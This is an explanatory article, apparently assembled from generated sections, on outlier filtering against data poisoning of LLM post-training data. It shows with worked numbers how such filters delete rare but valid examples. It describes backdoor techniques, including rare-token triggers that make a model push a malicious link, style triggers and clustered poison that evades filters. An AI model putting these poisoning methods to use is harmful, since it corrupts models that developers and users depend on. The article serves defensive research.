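# Collateral damage from outlier filtering of post-training data

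## Post-training data, poisoning, and filters that delete unusual examples

Outlier filtering is a defence against data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into data that someone else will use to train a model. Before training, the developer scores each example by how unusual it looks and deletes the highest-scoring ones. The method is older than large language models, and researchers now apply it to post-training data, the examples used to train a pretrained language model to follow instructions, hold conversations and solve problems. But honest examples can look unusual too. A correct proof in an obscure branch of mathematics and a question in Haitian Creole both stand out among everyday English requests, and a filter based only on unusualness may delete them along with the poisoned examples.

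### What post-training data consists of

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI in which each stage of training uses its own kind of data. Supervised fine-tuning uses demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt with a response worth imitating. For example, the prompt "Write 3 May 2021 in ISO format" might be paired with the response "2021-05-03". Training makes the model more likely to give that response to that prompt.

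Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. For example, if the prompt asks whether whales are fish, one response might say yes and the other might explain that whales are mammals, and the label would favour the second. People can supply these labels, but they don't have to. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a later open release from the same institute, the developers had a 32-billion-parameter model write each preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model write each rejected one, because they expected the larger model to nearly always do better.

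Reinforcement learning uses problems with no response attached. For example, a problem might ask for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, with 5050 as the reference answer. The model writes its own attempts, and a small program called the verifier returns 1 for each attempt that matches the reference and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the verifier runs the code against test cases. Lambert and colleagues also include instructions that a program can check, such as writing "exactly 3 paragraphs".

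All this data comes from many different people and models. Among the public datasets in the Tülu 3 mix, expert annotators wrote No Robots, volunteers wrote Open Assistant, and WildChat records real people's conversations with chatbots. Other models generated much of the rest. Lambert and colleagues gave GPT-4o about 250,000 short character sketches ("a machine learning researcher focused on neural networks") so that it would write varied problems, then had GPT-4o solve the math problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the programming ones. In the Olmo 3 demonstrations, even the answers to real users' questions come from another company's model, DeepSeek R1.

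Post-training now uses many more demonstrations than it once did. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the early standard recipe, from OpenAI's InstructGPT, used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, mostly written by humans, along with about 100,000 prompts for preference comparisons and another 100,000 for reinforcement learning. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model trained on 2.25 million demonstrations, 200,000 preference pairs and about 105,000 reinforcement-learning problems. Lambert and colleagues reviewed each of their candidate public datasets by hand, but reviewing a dataset as a whole is much less thorough than reading all 939,344 prompts that ended up in their demonstrations.

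### Poisoned examples, and why defenders look for anomalies

A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker has planted or altered to change the model's behaviour. A clean example is one that no attacker has touched, whatever its quality. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey mostly of image classifiers, sorts attacks by their aim. Some aim to make the model worse across the board, some to make it fail on a few chosen inputs, and others to plant a backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, which is a pattern chosen by the attacker, and then it does what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

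A backdoor in language-model data can be very simple. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, test a filter on question-answering demonstrations in which the attacker has inserted a rare token such as "cf" into some of the questions and added to each matching answer an invitation to click on a malicious link. A model that trains on enough of these learns to advertise the link whenever "cf" appears. Triggers need not be odd strings, either. In one of the attacks that Zhao and colleagues consider, the trigger is a style: the attacker rewrites whole questions in the manner of the Bible. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, also describe clean-label attacks, in which every altered example still has a correct answer, so that a human reader would find nothing to object to. (They distinguish data poisoning from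 model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Filtering the data does nothing against the latter.)

Getting such examples into a dataset may take little effort. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) consider attacks on data collection that could start with creating a user account. Cinà and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was supposed to learn language from its users and learned offensive statements from them. Datasets that draw on volunteers or public chatbot conversations are vulnerable in the same way, at least in principle.

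A defender who knew the trigger could search for it and delete every match. Usually the defender knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's goal, and the dataset is too large to read. Koh and colleagues describe the reasoning behind using anomaly detection in this situation. Poisoned data that closely resembles the clean data would hardly change what the model learns, so an attacker has to plant examples that differ from the clean ones. A defender who discards whatever looks too different therefore removes the attack without having to identify it.

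The argument has two weaknesses. Koh and colleagues dispute its premise that effective poison is unusual, because attackers can coordinate, for instance by placing poisoned points close together so that each one has near neighbours and looks ordinary. The second weakness matters more for collateral damage. Even if all effective poison is unusual, most unusual data may still be legitimate. The share that is poison depends on how much legitimate data is also unusual, which the argument does not take into account.

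### The filter in three steps

Koh and colleagues set out the general form for classifiers, and it carries over to language models almost unchanged.

1. Score every example. A function s assigns to each prompt x and response y an anomaly score s(x, y), a number that says how unusual the example looks by some measure, for instance its distance from the average example.
2. Pick a threshold τ. The filter flags every example whose score exceeds it.
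3. Delete the flagged examples and train on the rest, that is, on the examples with s(x, y) ≤ τ.

A filter judges whether an example is unusual relative to some reference, and the choice of reference affects which examples it deletes. In the scheme of Koh and colleagues, the defender has no certified clean copy of the dataset, so they fit the scoring function to the suspect data, poison included. Whatever is common in the dataset then counts as normal. GradSentry instead scores each demonstration separately, based on the update it would make to the model. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low scores of clean examples to their agreement with what the pretrained model has already learned. If they are right, that prior learning serves as the reference, which raises the question of how GradSentry scores an honest example that teaches something new.

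Filters set their thresholds in different ways. Koh and colleagues assume a defender who discards a fixed share of the data, such as the most anomalous 5% of each class, while Zhao and colleagues look for a gap in the distribution of scores. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets the cutoff so that each detector flags 2% of the examples, matching the share of poison in the original mixture, which a defender outside the laboratory would not know. A filter that discards a fixed share deletes that share even from a dataset with no poison.

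### Counting the mistakes

Three rates describe how well a filter performs, and they are easiest to tell apart using counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter gives the following result on a dataset of 10,000 examples, 100 of which are poisoned.

| | Flagged and deleted | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean examples | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| *of the clean: in a minority dialect* | *100* | *100* | *200* |
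| All examples | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, here 90 of 585, or about 15%. Even with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, this filter deletes more than five clean examples for every poisoned one.

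Poison is scarce, which lowers the filter's precision. If r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and π the poisoned share of the dataset, precision equals rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)). With r and f as in the table, precision is about 67% when a tenth of the data is poisoned, 15% when a hundredth is, and under 2% when a thousandth is. Experimenters often poison heavily; Zhao and colleagues use a tenth by default. Such experiments overstate the filter's precision in practice if real attackers control a smaller share. The false-positive rate does not depend on π in this way, so it transfers better between settings, though it can still change with the mix of the data.

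Many papers do not report the false-positive rate. They often give recall and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as Zhao and colleagues do. Readers then have to calculate the false-positive rate themselves. If r is recall and π is the fraction of examples that are poisoned, precision is P = F1·r / (2r − F1), and the false-positive rate is rπ(1 − P) / (P(1 − π)).

The filter deletes half of the 200 clean examples in a minority dialect (the italic row of the table), but only about 4% of the other clean examples. The overall false-positive rate doesn't show this difference. It stays at 5% because dialect examples make up so little of the dataset. The false-positive rate should therefore be measured separately for each subgroup, meaning any part of the data whose members share a property such as a dialect, a language, a skill or a source.

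Running a poison filter on data that contains no poison measures false positives directly, because every deletion is a mistake. *TraceGuard* (2026) includes a test of this type for a filter on paired images and text, and the same logic applies to language data. The test does not measure recall, so it complements the usual experiment but cannot replace it.

### Two meanings of collateral damage

Collateral damage is the clean data that a filter deletes, together with what the trained model loses as a result. The loss is not always proportional to the number of deletions. A filter that removes 5,000 near-copies of a common request may cause no measurable loss, while one that removes the only 200 examples of some skill may leave the model without that skill. Deletions are easy to count, but measuring the loss requires training the model with and without the deleted data and testing the abilities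 that data could have taught. For example, a general benchmark with no questions in a particular dialect will not show that the model has lost that dialect.

Some papers on poisoning use "collateral damage" for harm done by the attacker. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) defines target damage as the accuracy a classifier loses on the inputs the attacker aims at, and collateral damage as the accuracy it loses on all other inputs. The attacker wants to ruin performance for one part of the population and leave the rest intact, since a broad drop would give the attack away. In such a paper, "low collateral damage" means that the attack is stealthy, and is unrelated to how many clean examples a defence removed.

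### Outlier filters and quality filters

Developers delete a great deal of post-training data with no attacker in mind. They use quality filters, which are rules or models that remove examples their designers consider poor. The Olmo 3 developers, for example, removed demonstrations with incomplete reasoning, excessive repetition, mentions of other model developers, or too many Chinese characters. The last rule presumably targets reasoning that drifts into Chinese, a plausible fault when the models that write the demonstrations come from Chinese laboratories. Quality filters and outlier filters can both screen outside contributions. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* describes screening them either by anomaly detection or by judging whether the content is appropriate for training.

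A quality filter applies a stated view of what makes an example bad, which someone can dispute. An outlier filter flags an example only for being far from the others, without identifying what is wrong with it, if anything. Both delete examples that depart from a reference. For an outlier filter, the reference is usually the bulk of the dataset or a model's expectations. For a quality filter, it is an idea of good data, which often comes from a model as well. When the Olmo 3 developers prepared programming problems for reinforcement learning, they had a model write a solution and test cases for many of the problems and kept a problem only if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests. This check removes garbled problems, but quite possibly also sound problems that were too hard for the model.

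This is why evidence about quality filters helps with outlier filters, which have been measured directly less often. It can show which legitimate data tends to lie far from the references developers commonly use, and what a model loses without that data. It cannot give the false-positive rate of a particular poison filter, because the scores and thresholds differ. Exclusions by an outlier filter can also be harder to notice. The Olmo 3 developers sampled only English conversations from WildChat for their reinforcement-learning problems and documented this in their recipe, but an anomaly score could produce much the same result without anyone deciding to exclude other languages.

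### The legitimate data at risk

Four kinds of clean example are especially likely to sit far from the reference, and examples of rare skills are one of them. Of the 2.25 million demonstrations for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, 4,973 (about 0.2%) come from TableGPT, the source for tasks on tables. A filter that deleted the most unusual 1% of that mix would remove about 22,500 examples, more than four times the number from TableGPT. It could therefore delete every table example, though whether it would depends on how it scores them.

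Minority dialects of English are another kind, with grammar and spelling that most of the dataset does not share. Suspicion of them has a basis in real attacks, because a writing style can serve as a trigger, but a defender looking for unusual styles may also flag text from ordinary dialect speakers. Text in other languages, including text that mixes two of them, is a third kind. Aya, the only source listed as multilingual in the Olmo 3 mix, provides about 4% of the demonstrations.

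The last is the hard valid demonstration, a correct solution to a problem that most models or annotators get wrong. Its subject and language may be ordinary, but its answer is unusual because it contradicts what a typical model would predict, as a planted wrong answer also does.

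## Why rare but valid examples get high anomaly scores

Outlier filters can use several anomaly scores. Each compares a different input with a different reference, so which clean examples score high depends on the score used.

Koh and colleagues write the general anomaly score as s_β(x, y), where β is whatever the filter must estimate from the dataset before scoring examples. If the score is an example's distance from the average example, β is that average, and a source that supplies 0.2% of the examples gets 0.2% of the weight in it.

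### Loss under a trained model

An example has a low loss when the model gives the recorded response a high probability. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the usual score averages over the T tokens of the response:

s(x, y) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to token t, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A two-token response has a loss of about 0.40 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, and about 2.65 if they are 0.1 and 0.05. In the loss defence of Koh and colleagues, the defender trains a model on the full dataset, including the poisoned examples, and discards the examples with the highest loss under that model.

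Training minimises the average loss, so the model fits common patterns sooner than rare ones. *Learning from Long-Tailed Noisy Data with Sample Selection and Balanced Loss* (2022) reports an experiment on a version of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with some classes much larger than others and some labels replaced by wrong ones. After ten epochs (passes through the data), mislabelled images tended to have higher losses than correctly labelled images of the same class. But correctly labelled images of a rare class tended to have higher losses than mislabelled images of a common class. A filter that deleted images above a single loss threshold for all classes would therefore start deleting correctly labelled rare images before it had removed all the mislabelled common ones.

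That result suggests comparing losses only within a class. *Identifying Hard Noise in Long-Tailed Sample Distribution* (2022) gives less reason for optimism about rare classes, because real labelling mistakes resemble the class they land in, as when a porcupine is labelled "hedgehog". In a small class, genuine images stand out almost as much as the mistakes do, and neither the loss nor the model's confidence separates the two well. The findings probably differ because the CIFAR-10 experiment used random wrong labels, which are easier to spot.

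An example can also be hard for several reasons at once, and its loss alone is not enough to tell them apart. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) compared mislabelled examples, rare examples and complex ones, which come from a part of the data that is harder to learn. It measured learning time as the epoch after which a network always classified an example correctly. When 10% of CIFAR-10 was given random wrong labels, the network learned many of the mislabelled images at the same time as correctly labelled ones. In another test, classes were built out of subgroups ranging from 500 down to 32 images, and the network took longer to learn the smaller subgroups. In these tests, slow learning was therefore a better sign of rarity than of error.

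They proposed a different measurement, in which the developer trains on half the data, continues training on the other half, and records when the network forgets each example from the first half. The network forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly. On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, this forgetting time ranked a random mislabelled image as more suspicious than a random correct one 94% of the time, against 58% to 90% for measures taken during the first round of training. Those errors were random, whereas a backdoor is systematic. If an attacker's examples fall into both halves, the second half teaches the trigger again, so the network may not forget it.

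Poisoned examples may not have high losses. Koh and colleagues point out that an attacker can choose examples that the poisoned model will fit well. Some backdoors are easy to fit without any effort from the attacker, because they use the same text repeatedly. In *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, Li (2025) poisoned 1% of a set of school mathematics problems by changing every person's name to "James Bond" and every matching answer to "James Bond always wins." A small model quickly learned this response, while its accuracy on real problems rose by only a few percentage points. One repeated sentence is easier to learn than arithmetic. A filter that scored the data with that model after a few epochs might well give the honest solutions higher losses than the poisoned ones.

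### Perplexity

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

PPL(w) = exp(−(1/T) · Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁))

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 1.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, and a loss of 2.0 to about 7.4. Exponentiating does not change the order of the examples, so a perplexity filter and a loss filter with matching thresholds would delete the same examples if the model and the text were the same. In practice, the model and the text usually differ, because defenders tend to compute perplexity with a model pretrained on general text and often include the prompt, where many triggers appear.

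The clean examples at risk depend on whether the scoring model trains on the dataset being filtered. A loss filter that trains on the dataset can learn to assign lower loss to a subgroup if the dataset contains enough of it. A fixed pretrained model does not adapt, so text that was scarce in its pretraining data keeps a high perplexity however common it is in the post-training data. Chemical names, unusual programming languages and nonstandard spellings are likely examples.

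ONION, a defence against inserted trigger words, applies perplexity to single words. It removes each word in turn and measures how far the perplexity drops:

fᵢ = PPL(w) − PPL(w without word i)

Removing a stray "cf" from an ordinary question makes the text much more predictable, so "cf" gets a high score and ONION deletes it. A rare surname or drug name can score high for the same reason, even though the question may depend on it. When Zhao and colleagues used ONION as a baseline, accuracy on one set of questions fell from about 75% to 57%. ONION also did little against the Bible-style trigger, because no single word stands out in a question written that way. That trigger still worked more than 90% of the time on all four of their datasets.

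### Distance from a centre

Other scores start from a position instead of a probability. The defender represents each input as a list of numbers x, for instance word counts or an embedding, which a model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. The L2 defence of Koh and colleagues then measures how far x lies from the centre of its class:

β_y = average of x over class y
s(x, y) = ‖x − β_y‖₂

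Their slab defence measures distance only along the line that joins the centres of two classes:

s(x, y) = |(β₊ − β₋) · (x − β_y)|

Suppose a spam detector places the centre of ordinary mail at (0, 0) and the centre of spam at (10, 0). Two ordinary messages, one in Welsh and one a shop's newsletter, lie at (0, 6) and (4, 0). The L2 defence gives the Welsh message a score of 6 and the newsletter a score of 4, so it is more likely to delete the Welsh message, which is unusual in a way unrelated to spam. The slab defence gives them scores of 0 and 40, so it is more likely to delete the newsletter, which looks somewhat like spam.

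Demonstrations for a language model do not come in two opposed classes, so the slab score has no direct equivalent for them. For linear classifiers, Koh and colleagues describe the loss as a similar score that learns the relevant direction from the data. The L2 score is easier to adapt, because the defender can cluster the embeddings and use the centre of each cluster, or use one centre for all the data.

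A small subgroup lies far from such a centre largely because it contributes little to the average. Suppose a subgroup makes up a share q of a cluster, and its average lies at distance d from the average of the rest. The centre of the whole cluster is then qd from the majority's average and (1 − q)d from the subgroup's. With q = 2% and d = 10, these distances are 0.2 and 9.8. This happens even if nothing is wrong with the subgroup. If the subgroup grew to half of the cluster, both distances would be 5, and distance from the centre would give no basis for favouring either half.

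Some filters instead use the distance to an example's k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 5 in the experiments of Koh and colleagues. A subgroup of 50 similar examples then gets low anomaly scores wherever it lies. But if only three examples show some skill, the fifth-nearest neighbour of each is outside the group, which can give them high scores. If an attacker plants six near-copies, each has five close neighbours, so the filter keeps them and may delete the three valid examples.

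*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) derives a limit on the damage an attacker can do to a classifier whose owner first removes outliers. The derivation treats the model as though it had trained on all the clean data, including the clean points that the filter removed. Steinhardt and colleagues state that this requires outliers in the clean data not to have a strong effect on the model, and the filter not to be so aggressive that it removes important clean points. That condition is reasonable for a class of near-identical digits but doubtful for a post-training mix that contains rare skills.

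### Projection on the top singular direction

Distance weights every direction equally. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, instead look for the one direction in which the data varies most, because they expect a shared trigger to create such a direction. They work with image classifiers and use the following procedure.

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the hidden activations R(xᵢ), the list of numbers that a late layer of the network produces for each example.
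3. Subtract their average R̂, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
4. Compute the top singular vector v of that matrix, which is the direction along which the rows vary most.
5. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction: τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)².
6. Delete the examples with the highest scores and retrain.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same computation to models of program code. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) does not square the projection and flags only examples whose projection is far above the average. This avoids flagging clean examples at the opposite end of the direction. However, v and −v are equally valid singular vectors, so the defender needs some way to decide which end is suspicious.

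A lemma in Tran and colleagues gives a condition under which a threshold on the projection almost completely separates a small distribution from the main one. If the smaller distribution has share ε of the data, and σ² bounds the variance of each distribution in any direction, it is enough for the squared distance between their averages to be at least 6σ²/ε. This puts the averages about 11σ apart for a share of 5%, and about 55σ apart for 0.2%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller distances may also work.

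The smaller distribution need not come from an attacker. The lemma holds equally well for poisoned images, for table problems among general questions, or for Portuguese requests among English ones. The size of the group matters too. A subgroup with share q and offset d adds q(1 − q)d² to the variance along its own direction. With q = 2% and d = 10 that is 1.96, and if no other direction varies more, the subgroup determines v. Its average member then scores 9.8², or about 96, against 0.04 for the average member of the majority. A subgroup of ten examples in a million would rarely add enough variance for this to happen. The score therefore threatens mid-sized, distinctive subgroups more than the very rarest examples, unlike the distance scores. (The SVD defence in Koh and colleagues uses singular vectors in the opposite way. It flags examples that the main directions describe badly, which puts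 the very rare ones back at risk.)

Clean data always has a top direction as well. Tran and colleagues report that the largest singular value for the bird images in CIFAR-10 is about 1,194 without poison and 1,613 after the attacker adds planes labelled as birds. As written, the algorithm deletes the highest-scoring images under every label, attacked or not, and the number it deletes per label is 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned examples the defender expects. If the defender expects at most 250 and the attacker has poisoned one label out of ten, the filter deletes 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

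### Gradients and influence

The gradient of an example records how its loss would change with each of the model's weights, and training moves the weights the opposite way. GradSentry, the filter from Zhao and colleagues, takes the gradient for the model's final layer, which turns hidden activations into token probabilities. It keeps a corner of that matrix to save time, computes its 16 largest singular values σ₁, …, σ₁₆, and turns them into shares pⱼ = σⱼ / Σσ. The score is their normalised entropy:

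H̄ = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16

The score is 0 if the whole update lies along one direction and 1 if it spreads evenly over all 16. A gradient with one singular value of 85 and fifteen of 1 scores about 0.30.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a poisoned example scores high because it trains the model both to preserve the normal answer and to link the trigger to the malicious behavior, which spreads its update over more directions. By that reasoning, an honest example that teaches two things at once, such as a correct answer in an unfamiliar format, should also score high. And if clean examples score low because they match what the model has already learned, an honest example on unfamiliar material should score higher. GradSentry does flag clean examples in their question-answering sets, but the answers there are fairly uniform, so the results give little idea of how it would score a broad mixture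 of proofs, code and conversation.

Influence functions estimate how a training example z affects the model's loss on a test example z′:

I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L is the gradient of the loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The influence of z on z′ approximates how the loss on z′ would change if z counted slightly more during training. Rare examples tend to have large influence because examples that the model predicts badly usually have large gradients, and because the inverse of H enlarges the effect in directions that few other examples constrain.

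To avoid flagging every influential example, Li therefore changes the sentiment of the test sentences, for instance by adding "Not:", and recomputes the influence scores. The influence of a valid sentiment example should change sign, while a poisoned example, which links a name to a positive label whatever the sentence's sentiment, should keep a strong influence in the same direction. In a comparison where 3.3% of the examples were poisoned, using only one kind of rewording gave a precision of 3.5%, hardly better than picking at random. Combining six rewordings raised precision to between 66% and 100%, depending on the rule, except for one combined rule that reached 33%. But the method needs a task with an obvious opposite, and it is hard to say what the opposite of a cooking question would be.

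Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, measure the influence of whole features instead of single examples. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's performance on examples with that feature improves when the training set contains k + 1 of them instead of k. To estimate this for a planted red square, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10. Their filter removes the examples that carry the strongest feature. But a clean feature can also be strong. In their example, adding a picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed, while another picture with grass in it changes little. A rare subgroup that the model can learn from a few examples looks strong by this definition, and such subgroups are often the ones a developer most wants to keep.

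### The long tail

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why rare examples are hard to tell apart from bad ones. It models a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, divide by species, viewpoint and background. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, so their frequencies form a long tail. A dataset drawn from such a mixture will contain many subpopulations with exactly one example.

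When an example is alone in its subgroup, the other examples may say little about its correct label. The model then predicts it badly until it memorises it. Feldman defines memorisation by comparing models trained with and without the example:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained on S without example i]

A is the training algorithm, S the dataset and h the resulting model. A value near 1 means the model gets the example right only because it trained on that example. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, describes this value as the influence of an example on the model's prediction for it.

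An example that occurs once in a training set of n examples could come from a subgroup with a frequency of around 1/n, which Feldman calls atypical. Memorising it helps, because new inputs from that subgroup will turn up. It could also come from a subgroup so rare that the model will almost never see it again, which Feldman calls an outlier. A learner cannot tell from one example which kind it is, so it has to fit the outliers to get the benefit of the atypical examples. The same reasoning applies to labels that may be wrong, as long as the recorded label is still the most likely one. A filter cannot tell the two kinds apart either, so it deletes atypical examples along with outliers.

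Feldman also calculates what this costs. Each single example that the model fails to fit adds an expected error of

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup. The ratio is the expected frequency of a subgroup, given that the dataset contains exactly one example of it. Take 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law, so that the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then alone in their subgroup, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten classes, a model that only guesses on those examples makes about 7 percentage points more errors than the best possible learner, whose error is about 15%. Deleting them has the same effect as failing to fit them, if the model cannot work out their labels from the rest. If the tail contains only subgroups far rarer than 1/n, the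 cost almost disappears, so the loss depends on how the frequencies are distributed as well as on how many examples are unique.

Real datasets seem to fit Feldman's theory roughly. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later inspected the images that networks memorise and found a mix of outliers, mislabelled images and correctly labelled but atypical ones. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on language tasks using influence functions, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, counts the results as support. The survey also warns that memorising does harm when many of the labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising a rare example can also help a model with new combinations of features, which would mean that Feldman's theory underestimates how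 much a model loses by not memorising such examples.

The theory needs some adjustment for post-training because it describes a classifier that learns from one dataset, whereas a language model has already trained on a huge amount of text. A single French question among English ones may have a low loss if the model learned French in pretraining. An example's anomaly score depends on whether it is nearly alone in everything the model has trained on so far, and a subgroup's share of the post-training data is only a rough guide to that.

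Larger groups of examples are also ambiguous. An attacker's examples usually form a distinct group with a shared trigger, but the examples of any rare skill also form a distinct group. Khaddaj and colleagues created a backdoor by pasting hats onto pictures of cats without changing any labels, and a model trained on the data tended to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. They also found that adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture makes a model likely to answer "tennis ball", although nobody had planted that backdoor. They conclude that without assumptions about the clean data or the attack, no filter can distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature. A filter works when its assumptions happen to hold for the dataset, and a filter that assumes clean data has no small, tight, distinctive groups removes examples of rare skills along with backdoored ones.

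### High loss as a reason to keep an example

Research on fairness between groups starts from the same observation and does the opposite with it. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, study models that do well on average and badly on some group. One of their tasks is to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training data appear against water, so an ordinary model relies on the background and fails on waterbirds photographed on land. The method has two stages. The developer trains a model for a limited number of epochs and collects the examples it gets wrong, the error set E. Then the developer trains a second model in which each example in E counts λ times:

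J(θ) = λ · Σ over E of ℓ(x, y; θ) + Σ over the rest of ℓ(x, y; θ)

Accuracy on the worst group rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on the birds, and from 57.4% to 69.3% on a set of online comments where the task is to detect toxicity. Average accuracy on the birds fell from 97.3% to 93.3%.

The error set, the examples that the first model got wrong, shows what a loss filter would have deleted. The worst group made up about 1% of the training data in each of the four tasks, and the error set contained between 67% and 97% of that group. On the birds, deleting the error set would remove only about 5.5% of the training data, by calculation, but 87.5% of the worst group, waterbirds on land. Across the four tasks, though, only 2% to 19% of the error set came from the worst group.

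Liu and colleagues then replaced each bird image in the error set with a random one from the same group, and accuracy on the worst group fell by only 0.7 points. High loss on this data mostly reflected an image's group and had little to do with defects in the image itself.

This works only if the first model stops training early. If it trained long enough, it could fit every example and the error set would be empty. Similarly, with a loss filter, rare examples stand out only until the scoring model memorises them. Any poisoned examples it has memorised also look ordinary.

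Giving high-loss examples more weight is still not safe when an attacker may be present, because poisoned examples in the error set would also count λ times. Liu and colleagues assumed no attacker, and they needed a small validation set with group labels to choose their settings. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on the birds dropped to 62.5%, below that of ordinary training.

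### Three groups and one threshold

The following invented numbers illustrate the effect on the false-positive rate. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 examples in three groups, and the losses within each group follow a normal distribution. The 95,000 common examples have a mean loss of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The 4,900 rare valid examples have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The 100 poisoned examples have a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The filter deletes every example with a loss above 2.0.

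| Group | Examples | Deleted | Share deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 95,000 | 41 | 0.04% |
| Rare but valid | 4,900 | 2,450 | 50% |
| Poisoned | 100 | 69 | 69% |

The filter deletes half the rare examples because its threshold equals their mean score. Almost none of the common examples exceed the threshold, which lies 3.3 standard deviations above their mean. Overall, the filter deletes 2,491 of the 99,900 clean examples, a false-positive rate of 2.5%, and its precision is about 2.7%.

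Raising the threshold to 2.4 spares some rare valid examples, but the filter still deletes about 777 of them and catches only 31 of the 100 poisoned ones. The two groups overlap too much for any threshold to separate them, and the rare group is 49 times larger. At a loss of 2.2, the most common value for poisoned examples, there are about 43 rare valid examples for every poisoned one.

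## How much clean data poisoning filters delete

Filters tested in experiments usually do better than the hypothetical one above, but several still delete more clean examples than poisoned ones. The experiments cover different settings, including short classification tasks, question answering, mathematics and image-text pairs.

### A loss filter on instruction data

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on ten datasets, half for classifying text as positive or negative and half for detecting toxic comments. They took about 500 examples from each and spread 100 poisoned examples over five of the datasets. Each poisoned example was a strongly negative text that mentioned James Bond and was labeled "positive". After ten epochs, the model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond,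 averaged over thirteen tasks it had not trained on. Its accuracy on ordinary text did not change.

To remove poisoned examples, the filter deleted the training examples with the highest loss under a model trained for two epochs. Deleting 6.3% of the training set this way removed half of the poison. A model retrained on the remaining data had a misclassification rate of 35.2%, and its validation accuracy was 3.0% lower.

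The filter removed 6.3% of about 5,100 examples, or roughly 320. Fifty of those were poisoned and about 270 were clean, so it deleted more than five clean examples for each poisoned one it caught. Its false-positive rate was about 5.4% and its precision about 16%. The 50 poisoned examples it missed were enough for the attack to work about a third of the time.

It is unclear whether the 3.0% loss in accuracy came from having less data or from losing the particular clean examples the filter deleted. Wan and colleagues did not compare their filter with one that deletes 320 examples at random, or with one that deletes only the 50 poisoned examples. Either comparison would have helped to answer this.

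### Why the checkpoint matters so much

The result depends heavily on which checkpoint (saved state of the model) supplies the losses. Wan and colleagues also measured how much data the filter would have to delete to catch half the poison using losses from a model with no fine-tuning, or from one trained for six epochs. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

| Scoring model | Share of data deleted to catch half the poison | Clean examples deleted | Precision |
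|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 22.4% | about 1,090 | 4.4% |
| Two epochs | 6.3% | about 270 | 16% |
| Six epochs | 53.2% | about 2,660 | 1.8% |

The six-epoch filter is slightly worse than no filter, since deleting a random half of the data would remove half the poison.

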